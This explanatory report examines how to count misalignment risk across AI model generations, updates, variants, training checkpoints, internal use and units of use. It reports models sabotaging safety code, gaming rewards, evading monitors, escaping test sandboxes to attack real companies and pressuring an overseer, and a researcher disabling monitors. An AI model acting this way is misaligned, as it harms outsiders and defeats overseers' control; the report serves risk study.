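- Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, managed to confine the bad advice to medicine, but only by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. Without that penalty, training favoured general misalignment, which was the more efficient and stable solution.

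The training data doesn't have to be harmful, either. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. In unrelated conversations, it sometimes answered as if it were the nineteenth century. Few developers would have predicted this from the training data, though the behavior itself isn't dangerous.

Misalignment can also arise from a developer's ordinary training methods. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it began to deceive and to cooperate with malicious requests. When they had it work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases. Further safety training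 made it behave well in chat-style tests, but misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools.

These percentages are rates of bad answers or actions in models that researchers deliberately gave a chance to go wrong, so none of them is a version risk. A model that talks about enslaving people in one answer out of five would also not pass an audit. The experiments show that a small training run can change alignment broadly, but not how often a routine one does. The controls suggest that most routine runs do not. The damage may also be easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

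Rare failures could still add up. Suppose 99 patches in 100 leave alignment unchanged, and the other one has a 5 percent chance of making the model dangerous. The average new version risk is then 0.05 percent per patch, or about 1 percent over twenty patches. That is as much as the new generation in the earlier examples, even though a developer would be right to expect no change from any one patch.

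### An update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the update, so anyone counting named models would have recorded no new version.

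According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

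The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic weakens one argument for ignoring updates, which is that developers can tell in advance which ones matter. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it expected this one to be an improvement too. Sycophancy isn't the kind of misalignment this risk total covers, though, and Anthropic explicitly excludes it from its definition of sabotage. Users also noticed the sycophancy within days, and they would not notice misalignment so quickly if the model hid it.

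### Whether alignment drifts over many updates

Small updates that do little individually might also matter once they accumulate. Under what Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for systems that look aligned on a fixed set of imperfect tests.

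The argument compares an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot is in an unusual state, which random molecular motion tends to undo. Alignment is a specific state, so random changes to a model should likewise tend to undo it. Developers can counter this by rejecting models that fail their tests, but each round of selection also favours misaligned models that happen to pass.

Clymer and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that misalignment hidden from developers is also a very specific state, so random changes might destroy it just as readily as alignment. Models would drift towards hidden misalignment only if there were some asymmetry, for example if many more sets of goals were compatible with it than with alignment. They know of no experiment that has tested this.

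One simulation of how fast agents drift out of alignment starts with 10,000 aligned agents, which differ in how readily they drift and how easily developers can detect it. At each step some agents become misaligned, and the developers remove those they detect. Alignment falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the agents that drift fastest are soon removed. If releases behaved like those steps, the 90 releases from the 11th to the 100th would together add about as much misalignment as the nine from the 2nd to the 10th. Adding a fixed risk for every release would then greatly overstate the risk from later ones.

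But the result depends on the starting population. If few of its agents drift very slowly, misalignment has time to build up and become undetectable before the rate falls. A second simulation covers training that adjusts one model gradually. Each correction makes the model more aligned but the detector slightly less reliable, until the model scores as fully aligned even though it has lost its alignment. If the model loses some of its capabilities by fooling the detector, alignment no longer falls to zero.

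Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on real models to see whether they drift when nobody selects for alignment. The test scenarios made a model choose between acting properly and protecting itself. In one, a policy team asks for technical arguments about a proposed law requiring off-switches for AI. The model can assess the law accurately or exaggerate the difficulties to protect its own freedom to operate. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters drifted little. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict.

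They call the results inconclusive and think the hypothesis is probably false for current language models. One of their reasons is that the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero appears mostly harmless, even though DeepSeek did not train it to be harmless or honest. The results are too weak to justify adding a fixed amount of drift for every update. The concern about tests is harder to dismiss, because it also applies when a developer revises a model until it passes an audit. If the developer uses the same audit for ten releases, the tenth pass may be weaker evidence of alignment than the first.

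### Evidence that related models stay similar

Anthropic's main argument against counting each model as a new exposure is that successive models can be similar. It judged that Opus 4 differed only moderately from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already very widely used. Anthropic staff and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for misaligned goals in Sonnet 3.7. They had found no viable attempt at the kinds of sabotage that concerned the company, and the model's behaviour had not changed in major ways between testing and real use. Anthropic took this as partial reassurance about Opus 4, and in February 2026 it made the same argument to apply its experience with Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

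The argument weakens as the chain of models gets longer. If each new model shared 90 percent of the relevant properties of the one before it, and the differences were independent, a model five steps later would share about 59 percent with the original. So a developer has to keep collecting evidence on recent models instead of relying on evidence from an old one.

Even neighbouring models can perform differently in tests. When Anthropic gave models a hidden space for reasoning in SHADE-Arena, Opus 4 completed the harmful side task unnoticed in 26 percent of attempts, compared with 16 percent for Sonnet 3.7. When the monitor could read the models' extended reasoning, Opus 4 never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the side task, while Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11 percent of attempts. Opus 4 therefore looked more dangerous than Sonnet 3.7 in the first setup but safer in the second.

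A point release can also be safer than its predecessor in some ways and riskier in others. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 better aligned than Opus 4.7 on most measures, with far fewer reckless or destructive actions. But Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to manipulate through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed that gap in practice. A count that adds risk for every release would not reflect that most of these changes lowered it.

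Two audits that Anthropic published in February 2026 provide better evidence on fine-tuned variants. One examined a version of Claude Opus trained to refuse fewer requests. (The report names both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as the model's base.) Anthropic uses such models to test for dangerous capabilities because a normal model would decline to take part. The other audit examined Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 lightly fine-tuned for classified government work.

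| | Reduced-refusal Opus | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Almost no refusals | Fewer refusals in national security work |
| Deception and sabotage | Modest increase, within the very low range of recent models | Little or no change |
| Other effects | Much more cooperation with prompts saying that the model had already copied itself out of the company | More cooperation with apparent misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic intended |
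| Mentions that it may be in a test | Fewer | Fewer |

Anthropic found no evidence that the reduced-refusal model was deliberately underperforming, and no specific reason for concern about sabotage by Claude Gov. This supports counting a lightly fine-tuned variant as much less than a full new exposure. Yet in both cases, training meant to reduce refusals also affected other behaviour. These side effects were much milder than those in the emergent misalignment experiments, but in those experiments too, training changed behaviour it wasn't aimed at.

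The audits consisted only of automated behavioural tests. For evidence about the variants' internal workings, their behaviour during training and whether they recognised tests without mentioning it, Anthropic relied on earlier studies of the parent models, on the grounds that the variants were probably very similar. This weakens the audits as evidence of continuity between parent and variant, because they partly depend on assuming it.

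### Variants that nobody evaluates

Many other variants get no audit. Anthropic's February 2026 inventory has a category for models, other than Claude Gov, that the company or its customers fine-tuned. The most capable base for these models was Claude Haiku 4.5, their use was generally small, and their alignment is listed as "Not evaluated". The audit rule doesn't cover them because it applies only to models in broad use. Still, Betley and colleagues produced a misaligned GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers.

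The number of such variants matters less than how much people use them. Suppose that customers create 1,000 variants, each with a new version risk of 0.1 percent, and that a dangerous variant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm each hour. The chance that at least one variant is dangerous is then 63 percent. If each variant runs for only 100 hours, the chance that any of them does serious harm is about 1 percent. That chance rises to 63 percent if they all run long enough that a dangerous one is certain to do harm. Weak models with few permissions would also have a lower use risk, which is why Anthropic is concerned about only a few of its variants.

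That reasoning holds only while use stays small. A customer might start with a fine-tuned model that sorts documents and later let it run software unattended, with no further training to prompt a new assessment. The developer would also need to know about the change to reassess the model. Anthropic audited Claude Gov but did not monitor how government users were using it.

### One model under two names

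Sometimes a new name involves no new draw. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas, initially for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions. It offers Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

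If the weights shared by Fable and Mythos are dangerously misaligned, they are dangerous under both names. The safeguards, users and permissions affect the use risk. Suppose the version risk, the chance that the weights are dangerous, is 1 percent. Suppose also that dangerous weights would have a 50 percent chance of doing serious harm as Fable and, independently, a 40 percent chance as Mythos. The chance of harm under at least one name would then be 70 percent if the weights are dangerous, which makes the cumulative risk 0.7 percent. Treating Fable and Mythos as two separate draws would give about 0.9 percent.

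It isn't obvious whether the model poses more use risk as Mythos or as Fable. Mythos has fewer restrictions, but Fable has many more potential users. The safeguards that distinguish them are designed to stop people from misusing the model, so they may do little to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging an ordinary programming task.

One name can also cover more than one model. When the safeguards on Fable 5 detected certain topics, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A Fable 5 user could therefore be exposed to the version risks of two models, though most of the time Fable 5 and Mythos 5 users were exposed to the risks of the same model.

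### Counting only what is new

The evidence on updates and variants favours a count between the extremes. Each release should add only the part of its version risk that it doesn't share with its lineage (the other models derived from the same large pretraining run). The method for shared causes already allows for this, and the unshared part can differ between releases.

Suppose Mythos 5 had a version risk of 1 percent, and Anthropic made 5.1 and 5.2 by training it further, with each update adding a new risk of 0.3 percent. Suppose also that every version runs long enough that a dangerous one would certainly do harm. The cumulative risk is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.997 × 0.997, or about 1.6 percent. Treating the three versions as independent models with a 1 percent risk each gives 3.0 percent, and treating all six Fable and Mythos names that way gives 5.9 percent. Counting only the original model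 gives 1 percent, which leaves out the risk added by the updates.

The new part of the risk is a hazard, meaning the chance of harm given that none has happened yet. If Mythos 5 has run long enough to reveal any flaw it had, and has done no harm, version 5.1 carries only the 0.3 percent risk that the update added. An update can also remove a flaw, but this lowers future risk only if the developer withdraws the old version, and it cannot undo harm the old version has already done.

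However, a release can add risk even if its training creates no new flaw, because it may be capable enough to act on a flaw that the earlier version had but was too weak to use. The earlier version's harmless record would then be weak evidence that its successor is safe. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was apparently its best-aligned model so far but posed a higher risk than any before it, because it was more capable. Point releases can bring such gains too. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released. This is a good reason to have limits on reasoning progress and reinforcement learning as well as on fine-tuning.

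Even a new generation may count as less than one full new exposure. Developers often train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, and Anthropic notes that this often passes on the old model's tendencies. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor's training data, although Anthropic saw essentially no sign of such a motive in Mythos Preview. Either way, training a replacement might not remove a flaw, even if the replacement has its own pretraining run.

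Nobody has measured how large the new part is for any kind of release, but developers can assess it directly by comparing each version with the last. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta" for the part of the 5.2 system card on alignment risk. Such a comparison takes less work than a full assessment, but it inherits any mistake in the earlier model's assessment. If Anthropic had missed a flaw in Mythos 5, a comparison that found no change in 5.2 would miss it again.

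## Do training checkpoints and internal deployments count?

Comparing each release with the last one leaves out everything a model does before release, as well as models that are never released. A misaligned model can do harm without being released, so exposure begins when a model's weights first run somewhere they could affect real systems or leave something lasting behind, such as code or training data. For a leading model, that usually happens weeks or months before the public hears of it.

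### How a model runs before release

A model starts acting during training. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempt tasks in training environments, often with tools such as a command line. The weights keep changing, so "the model" at this stage is a series of checkpoints. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is supposed to keep the checkpoints away from real systems.

Developers also test what the model can do. For cybersecurity tests, they usually switch off the safeguards that protect the released product to measure the model's full ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that these tests run many thousands of times and favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles.

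Employees then use the new model as an agent on the company's own code and research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

Internal use may even be more dangerous than outside use. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* classes six of them as acting through the developer's own research, code, data or computers, and two as acting through other AI companies or governments. According to the same paper, Anthropic also argues that outside use adds less risk because there is less of it and customers use the models more conservatively.

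### Models that never reach the public

The August report described two internal models, which Anthropic calls Model 1 and Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable overall than anything the company had released by 15 July, the report's cutoff date, but less capable than Mythos 5 in some areas.

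Model 2 was further ahead in the kind of work that Anthropic would give it than in general capability. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, Mythos Preview 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 50.3 percent. On a general capability index, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A flaw in Model 2 could therefore reach the public through a later model trained on data it generated, even if Anthropic never releases Model 2 itself.

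Counting only public releases puts Model 2's risk at zero. It would also miss other models, since Anthropic routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, as it told Axios. Suppose a developer uses ten models heavily in a year and releases two of them. If each adds 0.3 percent of new version risk, and each runs long enough that a dangerous one would certainly do harm, the cumulative risk from all ten is 3.0 percent. Counting only the two releases gives 0.6 percent.

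A developer can watch an internal model more closely than a public one and can withdraw it at any time. This lowers the use risk, but only for the uses the developer monitors. Anthropic did not extend its after-the-fact monitoring to most forms of internal agent use until August 2026, after a series of incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular.

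- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden information and then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs, downloading user data and, in at least one run, deleting an account.
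- An internal research model, which Anthropic does not plan to release, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into systems that had nothing to do with the test. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable in January. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

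A count of public releases would leave out the research model and would include Opus 4.6 only in the finished version that customers received.

Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had changed its mind, because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent to be likely signs of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions.

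None of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, so these incidents are far from the catastrophes that misalignment risk refers to. But they show that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic replayed the run many times from the point where the model recognised the company, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays. Anthropic doesn't know whether successive decisions to stop are independent. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94 percent of the time. If the decisions all depended on a shared cause, it might never stop.

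OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The incident centred on an internal research model, according to a September letter from Casar, the member of Congress who had questioned Anthropic about its tests. OpenAI quarantined the model and postponed its largest planned training run.

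The UK government's AI Security Institute had an incident while testing Mythos 5 with internet access, which the Institute had deliberately allowed. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it, according to an earlier letter from Casar. Anthropic did not include this incident in its count of four, so even a complete list of a developer's own tests would omit what its models do in tests run by others.

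### How the rate depends on what Anthropic searched

Anthropic found six affected runs in its July review and seven in the larger search that followed. Dividing these counts by the number of runs gives a very different rate from dividing them by the number of transcripts (records of a model's work).

| What Anthropic searched | What it covers | Affected runs |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs | Cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
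| 481 million transcripts | All those of its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning, logs of subagents and more | 1 in 69 million |
| 9.2 million transcripts | The part of the 481 million that an automatic first scan flagged for signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |

The largest rate is nearly 3,000 times the smallest, although almost all of the affected runs are the same. The seventh affected run, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the July review had missed, so it would be wrong to divide seven by 141,006.

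The 141,006 runs come closest to a count of real exposures, but they may include many in which nothing could have gone wrong. Mowshowitz describes them all as occasions on which the AI had open, unintended internet access. Anthropic says only that Claude *could have* obtained access. If only a tenth of the runs had a working connection, the rate among those would be about 1 in 2,350.

Anthropic used the 481 million transcripts to check whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, including in reinforcement learning, and found none of similar or worse severity. But the transcripts are a misleading denominator, because many record work in which the model had neither an internet connection nor any reason to attack something. If Anthropic doubled its reinforcement learning and changed nothing else, the rate per transcript would fall by up to half without making anyone safer. Transcripts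 are also a poor match for runs, because the affected runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, while a subagent's log may record a small part of a larger job.

A more informative rate would count only the situations likely to lead to this behaviour. In at least three of the four incidents, the model couldn't complete the task within its intended limits and found a way to reach the internet. When Anthropic simulated a task whose only solution lay outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real behaviour, but they suggest that the rates in the table are low mostly because such situations are rare.

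A developer could therefore lower the rate by making the situation rarer or by changing how the model responds to it. These two improvements need different evidence. After a million ordinary tests without an incident, the developer would still know little about what the model does when a task becomes impossible and the sandbox is open.

The failures in the seven runs were also far from independent. Four involved the same model, task and company, and all seven took place in environments from one partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures. Isolating the environments properly would probably have prevented all seven, as Anthropic believes. But the models would still have been willing to take such actions, so the incidents had at least two causes, the test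 set-up and the models' weights.

All of these rates are also accurate only if Anthropic found every incident. It discovered the January incident in August, and before July it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. Monitoring that misses incidents makes a clean record less reassuring. In the earlier example, 10,000 hours without harm lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 1 percent to 0.37 percent. If the developer would notice only half of all incidents, the same apparently clean record lowers the chance only to 0.61 percent.

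### Assessing companies instead of releases

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR avoided counting models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and provided private information about how it used and monitored AI.

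METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity:

- *Means* covers what the agents could do. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
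- *Motive* covers whether they might try. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.
- *Opportunity* covers whether an attempt could succeed. Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic managed to disable or fool some monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could have read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once, and current models depend on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to do the same.

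METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that repeating such assessments periodically is much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing a single model when it becomes public. Internal use has no launch date to prompt an assessment. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic by late February, within METR's four-week window, but a review tied to its announcement would have come in April. It also makes sense to assess monitoring and security by company, because the same systems cover several models.

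The unit in METR's assessment is roughly a company-month, as in the AI Futures Project's proposed limit. It includes every checkpoint and exploratory model a company uses, so nobody has to count them. But a month in which a company tries out one new agent counts the same as a month in which it runs thousands. METR also didn't give a probability, so the four company-months can't simply be scaled up to a year. Even if they could, multiplying the early result by twelve would ignore METR's expectation that larger and more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

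The pilot's rules limit how far readers can rely on its findings. A company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the omission mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor especially relevant. It has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

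METR has also urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would make incidents easier to count, but to calculate incident rates, companies would also have to record how many agents they ran, for how long and with what access.

### How to count checkpoints

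Successive checkpoints from one training run are nearly the same model. Suppose a developer saves 150 of them, and each has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Treating them as independent gives a 78 percent chance that at least one is dangerous. But a flaw that appears early in training often persists to the end, so the true figure could be close to 1 percent.

Even so, a few days of training can change how a model behaves. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model had begun to exploit flaws in its rewards. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one, and adding needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, changed the training environments and resumed training. The discarded version had already acted in those environments, but the released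 model doesn't descend from it, so tests of the released model are poor evidence of how dangerous the discarded version was.

A run that went wrong could produce much worse checkpoints. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which cheating was possible. In cybersecurity simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and try to get around safety monitoring. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. During its spring overhaul of reinforcement learning, Anthropic had flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its normal training mix for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

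The version risk of the final weights can therefore be lower than the risk for the whole run. If the final weights have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and there is a further 0.5 percent chance that training produces a dangerous checkpoint and later corrects the problem, the run has a 1.5 percent chance of producing dangerous weights at some stage. The extra 0.5 percent adds to cumulative risk only if that checkpoint had a chance to do harm.

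To see how much the choice matters, suppose a developer saves 150 checkpoints and lets three of them work as agents on company systems, one after another, for one week, two weeks and six weeks. The first of the three has a version risk of 1 percent, and each of the others adds 0.1 percent. Any flaw persists in later checkpoints, and dangerous weights have a 10 percent chance of doing serious harm each week they are used.

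| What is counted | Cumulative risk before release |
|---|---|
| Public releases | 0% |
| The training run, once, at 1 percent | 1.0% |
| The three checkpoints with access, adding only new risk | 1.2% |
| The nine weeks in which those checkpoints work | 0.72% |
| All 150 checkpoints, as if independent at 1 percent each | 78% |

Counting training runs is the simplest reasonable method. An outsider would need only a list of a company's large runs, and the result is about right when the checkpoints that reach real systems are similar. The method overstates the risk from a failed run that never leaves its sandbox. The count also becomes ambiguous when a run branches, as happened when Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

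Counting only the checkpoints that have real-world access leaves out those that could do nothing. But the developer has to know which checkpoints had access. In all four of its incidents, Anthropic thought the test environment was sealed, so a list of the models it had knowingly connected to the internet for those tests would have been empty. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that really was sealed. The count therefore has to include checkpoints that could have reached real systems by accident, with some allowance for sandboxes that fail.

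That allowance needn't be small. Suppose checkpoints from a run make a million attempts at training tasks, and the sandbox fails in one attempt out of 100,000, so that about ten attempts have open access. If dangerous weights would do serious harm in one such attempt out of twenty, they have about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once. With a version risk of 1 percent, training alone would then add a risk of about 0.4 percent, more than half the risk from the nine weeks of deliberate internal use in the table.

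Counting time in internal use suits a model like Model 2 best, since it may work for months without ever being released. The total in the table is lower than the total for the three checkpoints because a dangerous model might not have done harm after nine weeks. The remaining risk, about 0.5 percent, carries over into public use if the developer releases the last checkpoint unchanged. Adding a full 1.2 percent for internal use and another 1.2 percent at release would count the same possible flaw twice.

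As with a model-year, though, the amount of work a model does in a week can vary enormously, depending on whether three engineers are trying out a prototype or a whole company relies on the model.

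## Should running time or actions be counted instead of models?

Counting generations, releases or checkpoints gives no more weight to a model that millions of people use for a year than to one that hardly anyone uses. Counting uses gives the widely used model more weight, and this count is n in the formula for version and use risk, v × (1 − (1 − u)ⁿ).

The amount of use matters most when u is low. Because copies of a model share the same weights, the total risk cannot exceed v, however long the model runs. But if a dangerous model acts only when a rare opportunity arises, the total may stay far below v for years and rise almost in proportion to use.

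### What to count as a use

Companies and researchers could measure use in at least six units:

| Unit | What one exposure is | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One request to the model | How many different situations the model meets | How much work the request sets off |
| Action | One step that affects something outside the model, such as a command or a payment | Occasions to do direct harm | How serious each action is, and harm through bad advice |
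| Task | One job from start to finish | The unit in which most tests of agents report results | How long the job takes |
| Token | One word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes | Computation, which companies already record for billing | Whether the model is acting or only reasoning |
| Instance-hour | One copy running for one hour | Time in which a model could plan or wait for an opening | How fast the copy works |
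| Calendar year | One year in service | Changes in the world around the model | How many copies are running |

Suppose one person asks a chatbot for a recipe and another asks an agent to repair a program. The recipe takes ten seconds and 500 tokens and involves no actions. The repair takes five hours, a million tokens and 300 actions. Each is one query, but the repair uses 2,000 times as many tokens and runs 1,800 times as long.

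The choice of unit matters because the ratios between these units change quickly with AI. When new chips double a model's speed, the same work takes half as many instance-hours, so the hazard per hour doubles even though the model behaves as before.

### From one step to many

If a model has the same hazard h at every action, the formula for cumulative risk over T actions shortens to

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

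If h, the risk per action, is one in a million, a repair of 300 actions has a risk of 0.03 percent. Ten thousand such repairs involve 3 million actions and have a cumulative risk of 95 percent. The risk passes 50 percent after about 693,000 actions. These figures assume that the model is dangerous. If it might not be, the whole expression is multiplied by the version risk v.

The chance of at least one incident differs from the expected number of incidents. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. The model gives one harmful answer a day on average. The paper treats this average as approximately the chance of at least one harmful answer in a day, but that chance is 63 percent, because some days bring several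 harmful answers and others none.

The formula also shows that a clean test proves little. If h is about 3/N, a model still has a one in twenty chance of getting through N actions without harm. After 10,000 harmless test actions, h could therefore still be 0.03 percent, which would mean about 900 incidents over 3 million actions.

### Forecasting behaviour that tests are too small to show

Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release them to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, proposes a way to extrapolate from a model's behavior in testing to its behavior after release.

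In an ordinary test, the model answers each query once and testers record whether it misbehaves. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries on which the model doesn't misbehave in an ordinary test may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion, and that difference gives information about untested queries.

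The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. For a release that will receive 100,000 queries, read off the score that one query in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

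The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight far enough into the tail.

An invented example shows how fast the danger can grow. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

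| Share of queries at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities this way. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a deployment. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50 percent. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once. This is cumulative risk with each query counted as one exposure.

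For their main tests, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions out of a model. They forecast from as few as 100 queries to as many as 90,000, or 500,000 for aggregate risk, where they reused queries. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of a line to the ten most dangerous. Converted from logarithms into multiples, the average errors were:

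| Quantity | Error from the ten highest scores | Error from the log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

A minority of very bad forecasts raised the average error to 50-fold, but 72 percent of the forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value. The log-normal curve also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method.

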